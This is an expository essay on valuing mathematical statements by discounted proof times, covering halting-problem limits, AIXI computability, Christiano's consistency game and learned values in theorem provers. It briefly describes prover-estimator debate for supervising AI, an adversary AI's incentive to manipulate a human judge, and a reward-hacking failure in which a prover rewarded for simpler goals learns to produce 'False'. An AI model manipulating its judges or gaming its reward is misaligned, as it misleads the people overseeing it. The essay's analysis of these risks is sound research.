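Kalshi, another large exchange, introduced interest on open positions in 2024, and Polymarket followed in 2025. Few long bets have settled since then, so *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) simulated the policy with language models as traders. The markets lasted either four days or two years, with or without interest, and all traders had the same information. Extending the wait to two years biased prices by 0.72 percentage points, compared with the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Maresca cites from Page and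 Clemen. Interest removed about 83 per cent of the loss of accuracy and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17 to 62 per cent.

The smaller bias may be closer to the pure effect of delay, because real traders usually know less about distant events and also have to wait longer for them. The bias may also be smaller because the traders were language models, which have behaved more rationally than people in some other market experiments. Real exchanges also pay interest at roughly the rate of a savings account, which is too little for someone who could earn more elsewhere.

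### When the bias matters

If the same computation will settle several statements on the same day, discounting multiplies all their values by the same factor. The robot's four digits are worth 0.092 each, and dividing each by the total of 0.366 gives back 1/4. The robot would choose the same digit with or without the discount.

In other cases we want the discounted value. Suppose a company can sell a chip only after the prover has proved φ, the statement that the chip's design is correct, and the chip loses one per cent of its value each day. The right to sell the chip is worth V(φ) times the chip's value today. Without the proof, the company earns nothing from the chip, however confident it is that the design is correct.

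Pearl looked for similar uses of belief functions. His 1999 email *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions* reprints an example about a school timetable. A teacher who hates working on Tuesdays plans to argue against any Tuesday class if an alternative exists. The teacher wants to know the probability that every workable timetable includes a Tuesday class for them, which can be much lower than the probability of being given one.

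But Pearl also thought such cases were unusual. An engineer looking for a fault in a circuit wants the probability that a part is broken, not the probability that the evidence proves it is. Replacing only the parts with a high probability of being provably broken could be a poor policy.

The robot can face the same kind of choice as the engineer. Suppose it can pay 0.48 now for an action that brings 1 immediately if φ is true, whether or not anyone ever proves φ. With a credence of 1/2, it should pay. If it used V(φ), which is 0.452, it would refuse. If it used the repaired price of 0.712, it would pay even 0.60 for the action and lose 0.10 on average. For decisions like this, the robot has to keep its credence separate from the cost of delay, as Horvitz and Klein do.

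## What can be computed, and how far the answer depends on the discount and the prover

Discounted values are poor credences, but they are easy to calculate, because a fixed number of days of the prover's output determines γ^τ to within 0.01. The same method works for much more elaborate ways of rewarding a reasoner, so none of them can separate all true statements from all false ones.

### Why no fixed discount can settle which programs halt

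Suppose a scheme pays a reward between 0 and 1 every day for each statement, and a program can calculate every one of these rewards. They can depend on proofs, on how similar statements turned out, or even on a logical inductor's prices. The value of a statement is then

(1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

where r₀ is the reward on day 0, r₁ the reward on day 1, and so on. The factor 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1. All the days after the first n together contribute at most γ^n.

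Ideally, every true statement of the form "this program halts" would have a value of at least 2/3, and every false one a value of at most 1/3. No scheme with a fixed γ can achieve this. Here is the argument for γ = 0.99.

1. Take any program and add up the discounted rewards for "this program halts" over the first 110 days. Call the total S.
2. The remaining days add at most 0.99^110, or about 0.331, so the value lies between S and S + 0.331.
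3. If the program halts, the value is at least 2/3, so S is more than 1/3. If it never halts, the value is at most 1/3, and so is S.
4. Comparing S with 1/3 would therefore reveal whether the program halts.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it halts. If one could, we could write a program that applies the method to its own code and then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is "halts" and stopping if it is "never halts", so the answer would be wrong either way. Changing the discount factor γ changes only the number of days in the argument.

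V(φ) misjudges true statements that are proved late. If a program halts, a record of its run proves that it does, so the prover will eventually list the statement. But with γ = 0.99, a statement proved on day 110 or later has a value below 1/3. A scheme that learned from similar programs could do better, but it would still misjudge infinitely many statements. If it made only finitely many errors, a list of exceptions could correct them, and the corrected scheme would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

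The lemma based on Tarski's theorem, which rules out payoffs that always track truth, concerns statements more complicated than halting statements. Halting statements do have such payoffs, which are 0 until the program halts and 1 on every day after that. The difficulty arises only when a fixed discount combines the payments into one number.

### Giving up the fixed discount or the known rate

With these payments, a program that halts on day 1,000 has a value of 0.00004 if γ is 0.99, 0.37 if γ is 0.999 and 0.90 if γ is 0.9999. In the limit as γ approaches 1, the values separate halting programs from all others, but no program can calculate that limit.

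The search also gets longer as γ approaches 1. The 110 days in the argument become 1,099 days for γ = 0.999 and 10,986 for γ = 0.9999. Choosing a separate γ for each program doesn't help either. Suppose we could calculate, for any program, a γ at which it would be worth at least 2/3 if it halted. We could then use the same argument to decide whether it halts, with a different number of days for each program.

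One can instead keep raising γ and report the latest value. The reports converge on the right answer, but at no known rate, like a logical inductor's prices. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) calls a quantity estimable if a program can approximate it to any precision chosen in advance, and limit-computable if a program can produce approximations that converge to it, even if nobody can tell how close the latest one is. A discounted sum of computable rewards is estimable, while the answer to "does this program halt?" is only limit-computable, because a report of 0 may always change later.

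A fixed discount similarly helps an agent that learns by trial and error. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) consider environments with finitely many states and actions, where the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action. They show that if a program can calculate a goal's score to any precision from the agent's history, the agent can learn to pursue that goal almost optimally, with high probability, after a number of trials it can bound in advance. Discounted reward meets this condition because the first part of the history determines almost the whole score.

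The same researchers had proved in 2022 that goals stated in LTL, a logic engineers use to describe behavior over time, lack this guarantee in general when they have no time limit. Suppose the goal is to reach a certain room eventually, and one of two doors opens with a probability of one in a billion per attempt while the other never opens. Without a discount, the agent is certain to succeed if it chooses the right door and certain to fail if it chooses the wrong one, but a few thousand trials would probably not reveal which is which. Since the probability could be smaller still, no number of trials fixed in advance is enough. With γ = 0.99, both doors are worth almost nothing, so the agent loses little by choosing the wrong one.

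### Expected reward in an unknown world

In the argument about halting, a program generates the rewards, so anyone can find their discounted sum by running it. V(φ) is an expected value, so it also depends on the probability the reasoner assigns to each proof date. Cutting off the sum still works if a program can calculate these probabilities. Otherwise it doesn't help, because even the expected reward for tomorrow may be uncomputable.

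Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent he proposed in 2000, is an extreme case. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every environment that a program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, as in Solomonoff's theory of prediction. It then chooses the action with the highest expected discounted reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts the choice of a time horizon or discounting scheme among AIXI's core assumptions.

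In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) determined how far such an agent is from being computable. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that there are finitely many possible actions, observations and rewards. The discount weights must have a finite sum, and a program must be able to approximate them from below. These conditions on the weights allow both a fixed γ with no last day and equal weight on all rewards up to a fixed last day.

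#### An agent that knows its environment

Suppose first that the agent knows its environment, that a program can calculate the environment's probabilities, and that the environment never stops responding. If a program can also calculate the discount, the agent can ignore everything beyond what Leike and Hutter call the effective horizon, the number of steps containing all but a small share of the total discount weight. For γ = 0.99 and a share of one per cent, this is again 459 steps. Planning that far ahead takes a finite calculation, so a program can find actions as close to optimal as we like.

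Exactly optimal actions are harder to find because of ties. If the values of two actions agree to a thousand decimal places, they may be equal or differ in a later place, and if they are equal, further calculation may never show it. A program can find an exactly optimal policy only in the limit. An agent that will accept a loss of 0.01 can stop calculating and pick either action.

#### An agent that considers every environment

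AIXI's hypotheses include programs that produce observations for a while and then compute forever without producing another. No general method can identify them, so AIXI can only approach the probability of an observation from below, by running more programs for longer. To predict the next observation, it has to divide one such probability by another, and this ratio can fall or rise as the two estimates increase. If the estimates are 0.2 and 0.5, the ratio is 0.40. It falls to 0.25 if the second estimate rises to 0.8, then increases to 0.75 if the first rises to 0.6. The ratio converges, but nobody knows when it is close to its final value.

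Leike and Hutter prove that this is enough for a nearly optimal version of AIXI to be limit-computable. For any history and any permitted loss, a program can keep revising its choice of action until it settles on one within that loss of optimal, though it can't detect when it has settled.

They also show that one cannot always do better. With a suitable choice of the programming language used to measure description length, AIXI assigns a weight of 1/2 to one special environment and a total weight of 1/8 to all the others. The special environment offers two actions. One gives a reward of 1/2 at every later step. The other gives a reward of 1 at every later step if a certain program halts, and 0 if it doesn't.

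If the program halts, the special environment gives the second action a lead of 1/4. The other environments can reduce this lead by at most 1/8, so the second action is better overall by at least 1/8. If the program doesn't halt, the first action is better by at least 1/8. The choices of an agent that always came within 1/9 of the optimum would therefore show whether the program halts, so no program can compute them. The discount doesn't prevent this, because the difficulty already affects the next reward.

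Exact AIXI is not computable in any language. If a program could predict all its choices, we could build an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent follows the predictions, and 1 at every step after it first departs from them. AIXI assigns this environment some positive weight, say 0.001, so departing always has an expected value of at least 0.001. As AIXI keeps receiving zeros, its estimate of the value of following the predictions eventually falls below 0.001. It then departs from them, so the predictions were wrong.

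Leike and Hutter say in their summary that exact AIXI is not even limit-computable, but they prove this only for two closely related agents. One is the optimal agent for a specially built environment, provided the agent breaks ties in a fixed way. The other is AIXI under Hutter's original definition of value, for at least one choice of language. They prove that AIXI under the definition they recommend is not computable. Their method for choosing its actions exactly needs more than limit computation, but their lower bound doesn't rule out a method that needs less.

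The two definitions differ in how they value environments that can end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives a reward of 0.01 followed by zeros forever. The original definition counts only rewards in histories that continue forever, so the second action has the higher value. The newer definition counts every reward received, so the first action has the higher value.

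*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that, under the original definition, nearly optimal AIXI is limit-computable if the agent has a fixed lifetime, but is not always limit-computable if the agent discounts rewards over an infinite future. Discounting does not prevent this because it does not apply to the question of whether a history survives forever.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) prove that a program can approximate AIXI's starting value from below if the possible rewards include 0 and none are negative. The program's estimates never fall, so each is a lower bound on the true value. This can fail when rewards can be negative. As they point out, the result doesn't directly improve on Leike and Hutter's nearly optimal agent, which needs only estimates that converge.

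When a hypothesis stops making predictions, this is usually interpreted as the agent dying and receiving no more rewards. Wyeth and Hutter propose a new interpretation, that the agent may only be ignorant of what comes next, and they calculate its value by assuming the worst. If the lowest possible reward is 0, both interpretations give the same value. V(φ) has a similar ambiguity, since it assigns a value of 0 to a search that runs out of time, whether or not φ is true.

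### When changing the discount changes the ranking

A known reward stream is therefore much easier to value than an unknown world, but its value still depends on the discount factor and the prover. With γ = 0.99, if the prover finds a proof on day 10, the claim's value is 0.904. A prover ten times slower finds the proof on day 100, which lowers the value to 0.366. Slowing every proof down tenfold has the same effect as replacing γ with γ^10, about 0.904 here, so a slower prover is equivalent to a less patient reasoner.

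If the reasoner knew every proof date, this setting would change the values but not their order, because an earlier proof is always worth more. The order can change when some proofs may never come. Suppose a reasoner has a credence of 0.9 in one statement and 0.5 in another. The prover will prove the first on day 200 if it is true, and the second on day 10 if it is true.

| Statement | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.99, prover ten times faster |
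|---|---|---|---|
| Credence 0.9, proof on day 200 | 0.121 | 0.737 | 0.736 |
| Credence 0.5, proof on day 10 | 0.452 | 0.495 | 0.495 |

The ranking reverses at a γ of about 0.997. Even someone who is sure of both credences and both dates can't tell which claim is worth more without knowing whether rewards lose 0.2 or 0.4 per cent of their value each day.

How far ahead an agent looks also depends on the shape of its discount function. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) tabulates the effective horizons of several discount functions. With a fixed γ, the horizon stays the same length. If a reward on day t has weight 1/t², the horizon containing 99 per cent of the remaining weight is about 99 times the agent's age, so the agent looks about 990 days ahead on day 10 and about 99,000 days ahead on day 1,000.

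The discount affects what an agent can learn. Leike and Hutter describe a limit-computable agent whose average shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero in every computable environment. This guarantee holds for a fixed discount factor γ, but no agent can have it if the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, because the future that matters then extends further and further ahead.

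### When changing the prover changes the value

Two provers for the same theory can also list its theorems in different orders. For any theorem, we can write a prover that lists it on day 0 and then continues as before, which raises the theorem's value to 1. AIXI similarly depends on the language that determines its weights. Leike shows that an unlucky or malicious choice of these weights can make AIXI behave very badly.

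A common way to avoid choosing among programs is to run them all side by side. The first prover gets half of the computing time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. The combined search then takes at most 1,024 times as long as the tenth prover alone. Computer scientists often ignore such constant factors, but they matter when rewards are discounted. A proof that the tenth prover finds on day 1 could arrive on day 1,024, which reduces its value from 0.99 to 0.00003. We can't always choose the fastest program instead. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for some computable functions, every program can be replaced by a much faster one.

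#### Theorems with only very long proofs

The choice of axioms can matter more than speed. In 1936, Gödel showed that stronger axioms can drastically shorten some proofs. His method of self-reference gives an example: "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than 10^(10^100) symbols."

1. Suppose the statement had such a short proof. Peano arithmetic could check it symbol by symbol and so prove that a short proof exists. This would refute the statement, so Peano arithmetic would contradict itself.
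2. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, there is therefore no short proof, and the statement is true.
3. Peano arithmetic can still prove it, by going through every string of fewer than a googolplex of symbols and checking that none is a proof of the statement. This takes at least a googolplex of symbols.

Suppose that on day n the prover lists the theorems with proofs of at most n symbols. The statement's value is then at most 0.99 to the power of a googolplex, which has more zeros after the decimal point than there are atoms in the observable universe. An independent statement has a value of exactly 0, and no practical decision could depend on the difference between the two values.

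If we add the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the first two steps become a short proof. A prover that found this proof on day 10 would give the statement a value of 0.904, whereas without the axiom the value is nearly 0. The values differ this much even though both theories prove the statement, and anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic can be confident that it is true after reading those two steps.

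Most theorems have low values for a simpler reason. A prover lists only finitely many theorems a day, so with γ = 0.99 all but finitely many are worth less than 0.01. These low-value theorems can be short and simple to state, because no program can calculate a limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof from the length of the theorem. If one could, we could decide whether any statement was a theorem by searching all proofs up to that limit, which no general method can do.

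### A real deadline and a real machine

The best reply to these objections is that a real agent's situation determines its discount and prover. The discount comes from a deadline or a daily chance of losing the reward, and the prover is whatever software and computer the agent has. If a research programme has a one per cent chance of closing each day, its director should prefer the claim in the table above that may pay on day 10. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the director should prefer the one that may pay on day 200.

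The halting problem also matters less to such an agent. It only needs to recognise programs that halt soon enough to bring it some reward, and it can find these by running them. If it is rewarded only for proofs, it is right to ignore a theorem whose shortest proof has a googolplex of symbols.

A result about learning agents supports treating the machine as part of the problem. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for suitable pairs of time limits and any chosen margin, there is a task in which an agent with the larger limit outperforms every agent with the smaller one by that margin. The proof takes a problem that every program within the smaller limit gets wrong in some situation and attaches a large penalty to the error. An estimate of the task's value that ignored computing time would be wrong for at least one of the agents.

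On this reply, V(φ) describes the reasoner's situation as well as the statement. Suppose a claim pays its holder only when the holder proves the statement. An owner who needs until day 100 to find a proof values the claim at 0.366, while someone who can find one by day 10 values it at 0.904. Both gain if the owner sells it to the faster prover for 0.50, even if they agree about whether the theorem is true. A third person could not interpret either value without knowing the prover and the discount behind it.

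The reply is also less helpful for conjectures that may stay open for decades, because computers are replaced within that time. A search that would take a century at today's speed would finish in a little over six years if the prover's speed doubled steadily every year. With a daily γ of 0.9999, this raises the value of a proof that is sure to be found from 0.026 to 0.80. A reasoner would therefore have to forecast how fast computers will improve before it could value the theorem.

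## Where the reward comes from when nobody can check the answer

A reasoner can learn V(φ) from statements the prover has already settled, but it needs values for statements that are still open. No reward has arrived for those, so nothing corrects a bad estimate. Oesterheld's auction avoids this problem only because the agent receives a reward promptly after every choice.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes the difficulty in *Learning and logic*, an essay on the website Arbital. He considers a program f that is simple to write down but far too slow to run. It takes two inputs and returns 0 or 1, and the task is to find, for a given x, some y with f(x, y) = 1. In the robot's case, x could be a position in the list of primes and y a digit, with f(x, y) = 1 if the prime in that position ends in y. If f were fast, one could run it after every guess and reward the learner for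 the right ones. When f is too slow to run, nobody can check the guesses this way, so nobody knows which ones to reward. Christiano wrote that he knew of no reasonable algorithm for this case.

### Training on the easy statements

The obvious method is to train a model on statements simple enough to check and then apply it to harder ones. This gives the model no training on the statements that matter, and nobody can tell whether it does well on them.

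The logarithmic integral, a standard estimate of the number of primes up to n, is too high for every n above 1 that anyone has checked. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low, and mathematicians now know that this happens for some n with at most 317 digits. If a model were trained on statements of the form "the estimate is too high at n", every training example would be true, and the data would give no sign that any other statement of that form is false.

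Christiano thinks a model could plausibly generalize a simple function such as multiplication to larger cases. But estimating whether a sentence is true draws on a much wider range of abilities, and he would not be surprised if many models that did well on easy sentences behaved absurdly on hard ones. Training on people's best guesses about the hard sentences does not help much either, because the model would then learn to predict the guesses.

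### A game about consistency

Christiano's alternative uses a test that doesn't require knowing the answers. A function P, such as a neural network, assigns a probability to any sentence. A second learner, A, earns a reward by finding inconsistencies in P's probabilities. The sentences may contain variables, so "x + 0 = x" means the equation holds for every x. A can challenge P in four ways.

| Challenge | What P must satisfy | Example |
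|---|---|---|
| Splitting | P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) | See the round below |
| Special case | Adding an instance of a general claim leaves its probability unchanged | "x + 0 = x, and 7 + 0 = 7" is as probable as "x + 0 = x" |
| Equivalence | Obviously equivalent sentences have equal probability | "φ and ψ", "ψ and φ" |
| Observation | A fact that somebody has observed has probability 1 | The output of a program that has finished running |

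A round might go as follows.

1. A chooses a splitting challenge. It takes "the 10^100th decimal digit of π is even" as φ and "the next digit is even" as ψ.
2. Separate copies of P assign 0.5 to φ, 0.4 to "φ and ψ" and 0.4 to "φ and not ψ".
3. The last two values add up to 0.8 instead of 0.5. The closest consistent values are about 0.608, 0.304 and 0.304.
4. P's penalty is the total KL divergence (a standard measure of the gap between probability distributions) between its values and the consistent ones. This comes to about 0.065, and A's reward is the same amount.

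Nobody had to know either digit to run this check. But P could pass it next time by raising its value for φ to 0.8, which would be a worse estimate than 0.5. Only further challenges could rule that out. A can force P to be right about the result of a computation by going through it one step at a time, but a digit this remote would need far too many steps.

If P could pass every possible challenge, its probabilities would form a distribution over the models that fit the observations, as in Gaifman's theorem. If A used only observations, the game would be ordinary training on checkable statements, so any ability to judge harder sentences has to come from the other three challenges.

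These challenges let A use mathematical induction against P, even though the rules don't mention it. Suppose P is confident that a property holds for 0 and that it always passes from n to n + 1, but doubts that it holds for 1,000,000. No single challenge exposes the mistake, but A can ask about 500,000 and keep halving the interval. After about twenty questions, it will have two neighbouring numbers that P treats differently. The difference may be tiny, because P's confidence could fall by a millionth of the total at each step. Christiano argues that a cleverer search can keep the loss from being worse than that.

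#### Challenges that don't matter

P can never become fully consistent, so A can keep collecting rewards forever. P will improve only on the kinds of questions A tends to ask, which may be unrelated to the sentence we care about. Christiano calls this the most important deficiency and says that without a correction "the whole thing is useless".

He considers giving A more reward for challenges about sentences that P regards as correlated with the target. But if P treats two connected sentences as independent, A gets no reward for revealing the connection. He also considers training a separate function to judge relevance, or favouring short sentences. He finds no principled reason to expect any of these to work.

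#### Evidence that isn't a contradiction

Mathematicians often believe a statement because of a statistical pattern or an argument that usually works. P and A could both learn to use such arguments, but A can't win a round with one, because only logical inconsistencies count under the rules. P may therefore have no incentive to believe a statement even when it could work out that the statement is probably true. Christiano thinks this problem is less clearly fatal than the one about relevance, but more fundamental.

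A human judge could accept a wider range of arguments. But a powerful A would then have a reason to manipulate the judge, and the judge would have to weigh many partial inconsistencies against each other.

#### Later versions of the game

*On Learning to Prove* (Huang, 2019) proposes a related game in which two players take turns testing whether descriptions of possible worlds are consistent, and learn their beliefs through self-play. Huang didn't implement the game. Even with a single relation and two nested quantifiers, there are 2^512 descriptions to consider.

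*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more closely related game for supervising AI systems. A prover breaks a question into subclaims, and an estimator gives each a probability. The prover then picks one subclaim and must say whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on smaller claims until a human can judge the last one. The reward comes from that last claim, which somebody can check. Every challenge is part of an argument about the original question, which reduces the problem of relevance.

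Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with not much more computation than the prover can always find probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth. Like a logical inductor's prices, these estimates only have to withstand an opponent with limited computation. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly affect the conclusion. A long proof that fails if any one step fails may not be stable, in which case the protocol rejects it even if it is correct.

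### What trained provers learn to predict

When Christiano wrote his essay, he thought machine learning was not yet strong enough for most people to find such projects worthwhile. Theorem provers have since become far stronger, but their reward mostly comes from a proof checker, as it does for V(φ). Their learned values show what a reasoner can learn from that reward.

Sanchez-Stern, Varghese and colleagues (2024), in *QEDCartographer*, trained values very close to V(φ) for proofs in Coq. A proof consists of commands called tactics, each of which finishes a goal or replaces it with new ones. The value of a goal is

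V(goal) = γ × (the product of the values of the goals that the best tactic leaves).

If the tactic finishes the goal, no goals remain and the product is 1, so the value is γ. A goal that needs n tactics therefore has a value of γ^n, as in Kusumoto's prover, but here there is no separate reward for finishing a proof.

They avoided rewarding signs of progress because such rewards can backfire. A program rewarded for simplifying its goal could learn to replace every goal with "False", which is very simple but usually impossible to prove. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) tested three finer-grained rewards in another prover. One did slightly better than a plain reward for success or failure, and the other two did slightly worse.

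#### Do the values help the search?

Sanchez-Stern and colleagues compared searches that differed only in how they ranked unfinished proofs. On theorems about a verified compiler, the search that used the learned values proved 22 per cent more theorems than the one that used the probabilities of the tactics used so far. On a larger collection of Coq projects, the full system proved 21.4 per cent of the test theorems, against 19.8 per cent for the best earlier neural-network tool. With the same limit on search steps, the full system proved 271 theorems that the earlier tool did not, and the earlier tool proved 87 that the full system did not.

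The choice of discount made little difference. Of the four values of γ tested, 0.5 led to 94 proofs on the compiler theorems and 0.99 led to 99, and there was no significant trend. This is not very surprising, because the search converts each value back into a number of steps, so γ would cancel out if the values were exact.

The discount doesn't cancel when the network is unsure. Suppose a goal is equally likely to need five steps or to be a dead end worth 0. Its value is then 0.5 × γ^5. The doubt lowers the value as much as one extra step would if γ is 0.5, about seven if it is 0.9 and about 69 if it is 0.99. The discount therefore sets how many extra steps the search will take to avoid a risk. Proofs were somewhat longer at 0.99 than at 0.5, as expected, but that difference wasn't significant either.

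#### Adding, multiplying or taking the worst

AlphaProof and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (Google DeepMind, 2024). AlphaProof loses a point for each step, so the value it gives a goal is roughly minus the number of steps still to come. The same network suggests the steps and estimates the values (*AI for Mathematics*, 2026). When a goal splits, the search turns first to the part with the lowest value, because the longest branch determines when the proof is complete (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics*).

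Multiplying the discounted values of the parts adds their step counts, which suits a single worker who proves one part after another. If the parts need 10 and 20 steps, the total is 30 steps, and with γ = 0.99 the value is 0.74. Two workers in parallel would finish after 20 steps, which gives a value of 0.82.

If the values are chances of success, multiplying them also assumes that the parts succeed or fail independently. Two goals that depend on the same doubtful lemma might each have a 50 per cent chance of being proved. The product is 25 per cent, but the chance of proving both could be 50 per cent.

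*LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures cost in money instead of steps. A language model predicts how much it will cost to prove an open goal in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The system adds up the predicted costs of each plan's parts and chooses the cheapest available plan. It then uses the results of its attempts to correct its predictions. If a prediction counts for as much as one finished attempt, a predicted cost of $0.10 and an actual cost of $0.40 give a new estimate of $0.20, their geometric mean. A failed attempt raises the estimate by a fixed factor.

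With a limit of $3 per problem, LEVER solved 96.3 per cent of 80 university competition problems at an average cost of $0.95. An agent that worked on each problem in one long conversation solved 80 per cent at an average cost of $1.44. But Jain and colleagues attribute the saving to shorter conversations, which more than halved the text the model had to read. The predictions rarely led LEVER to reject a plan, so the comparison gives little evidence of how much the values themselves helped.

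### Deciding where to spend effort

*VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested a value that sets each theorem's search budget. After a few failed attempts at a theorem, a language model estimates the chance that a longer search will succeed, and theorems with low estimates get a much shorter search. Among theorems given a chance below 0.1, the search solved 2 of 23 with one model and 1 of 29 with another.

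Those figures could partly be the result of the short searches. A better test is to compare them with searches run without the estimates. With the first model, these took 41 per cent more work and proved one more theorem. With the second, they took 26 per cent more work and proved five more. The estimates therefore saved a good deal of work and lost only a few proofs.

Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026), in *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works*, explain why accurate values should help. They define the value of a goal as the probability that a given prover finds a proof within a fixed number of calls to the checker. V(φ) is the same kind of quantity with a random time limit. They prove that a prover that always follows its learned values loses at most

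2 × (average number of calls per theorem) × (largest error in the values)

from the best possible success rate. With an average of 20 calls and errors of at most 0.005, the loss is at most 20 percentage points. Small errors matter because the prover has a chance to go wrong at every call.

The guarantee covers only the kinds of goals that appeared in the training data. Sonoda and colleagues therefore explain success on familiar theorems but do not answer Christiano's worry about unfamiliar ones.

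A prover can also work without explicit values. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) let a language model work on a Lean file, see the errors, summarise what it has learned and try again until it succeeds or the money runs out. With the same model, this loop proved 598 of 672 competition problems at about $1.08 each, while a system that planned and divided up its proofs solved 597 at about $1.47 each.

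The loop also did better for its cost than the more elaborate AlphaProof Nexus on five open problems posed by Erdős. *OEIS Open* (2026) explains that AlphaProof Nexus's unfinished proofs have "no objective fitness", so the system ranks them by having other language models compare their plausibility, clarity and novelty. A general model presumably makes a similar judgement itself when it decides whether to continue with an approach. The results for h1 show only that a capable model may not need a separate number for such judgements, not that the judgements are useless.

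### Do the values say anything about truth?

A high value is good evidence that a statement is true if the prover is sound and the estimate is reliable, because only provable statements earn the reward. A low value is much harder to interpret, because the training examples of failure can include both false statements and true ones that were too hard to prove. *Aristotle* (2025), a report by the company Harmonic on a prover that solved five of the six Olympiad problems in 2025, describes training values on proved goals and on nearby goals that were "disproven or unproven after significant effort".

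Suppose 70 of 100 goals are true and the prover proves half of the true ones. That leaves 65 unproved goals, of which 35 are true and 30 are false. Someone who knows only that the prover failed on a goal should still give it about a 54 per cent chance of being true. A network that learned to give all 65 a value of 0 would correctly predict the prover's failures but underestimate the chance that these goals are true.

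QEDCartographer has the same limitation. It trains a goal's value towards 0 if every tactic suggested by a separate program produces an error. This can happen even when the goal is true, if the suggestions don't include the right tactic.

A value may not fall even when the reasoning already contains an error. The idealized value in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* falls to 0 at the first mistake, which the proof checker can detect. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports preliminary experiments on a general language model whose reward depended on the final answer. The value did not fall where the model made an error that later led to a contradiction. It rose when the model confirmed a conclusion, but not at the earlier steps that led there. The value estimated whether the final answer would be right,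 as it was trained to do.

#### Searching for a disproof as well

Aristotle can also use part of its search to try to prove the negation of a goal. While checking chapters of a textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao, it found four exercises that were false as written and gave a counterexample to each. The counterexamples prove that the exercises are false, which a low value could not do. In VERITAS, by contrast, the language model marked 9 theorems as false in one run and 12 in the other without having to disprove them, and the search then proved one of these theorems.

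Even a disproof may be about the wrong statement. Moalla and colleagues found a short disproof of a Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, which Perelman had proved two decades earlier. The Lean version was missing a condition. A claim on its negation would have had a value close to 1, but it would have been a serious mistake to read that as doubt about the conjecture itself.

A prover that searches for both a proof and a disproof of each goal could learn separate values for the two outcomes and distinguish unresolved goals from false ones. This would remove one source of confusion from the training data, but if both searches failed, the answer would still be unknown.

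Sometimes a statement that nobody could check becomes checkable. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 Lean statements listed as open and settled eight. If a model had recorded its probabilities for all 236 beforehand, those eight would have been a small test of the transfer that Christiano distrusted. They would not fairly represent the rest, because a prover first settles the statements that are easiest for it.
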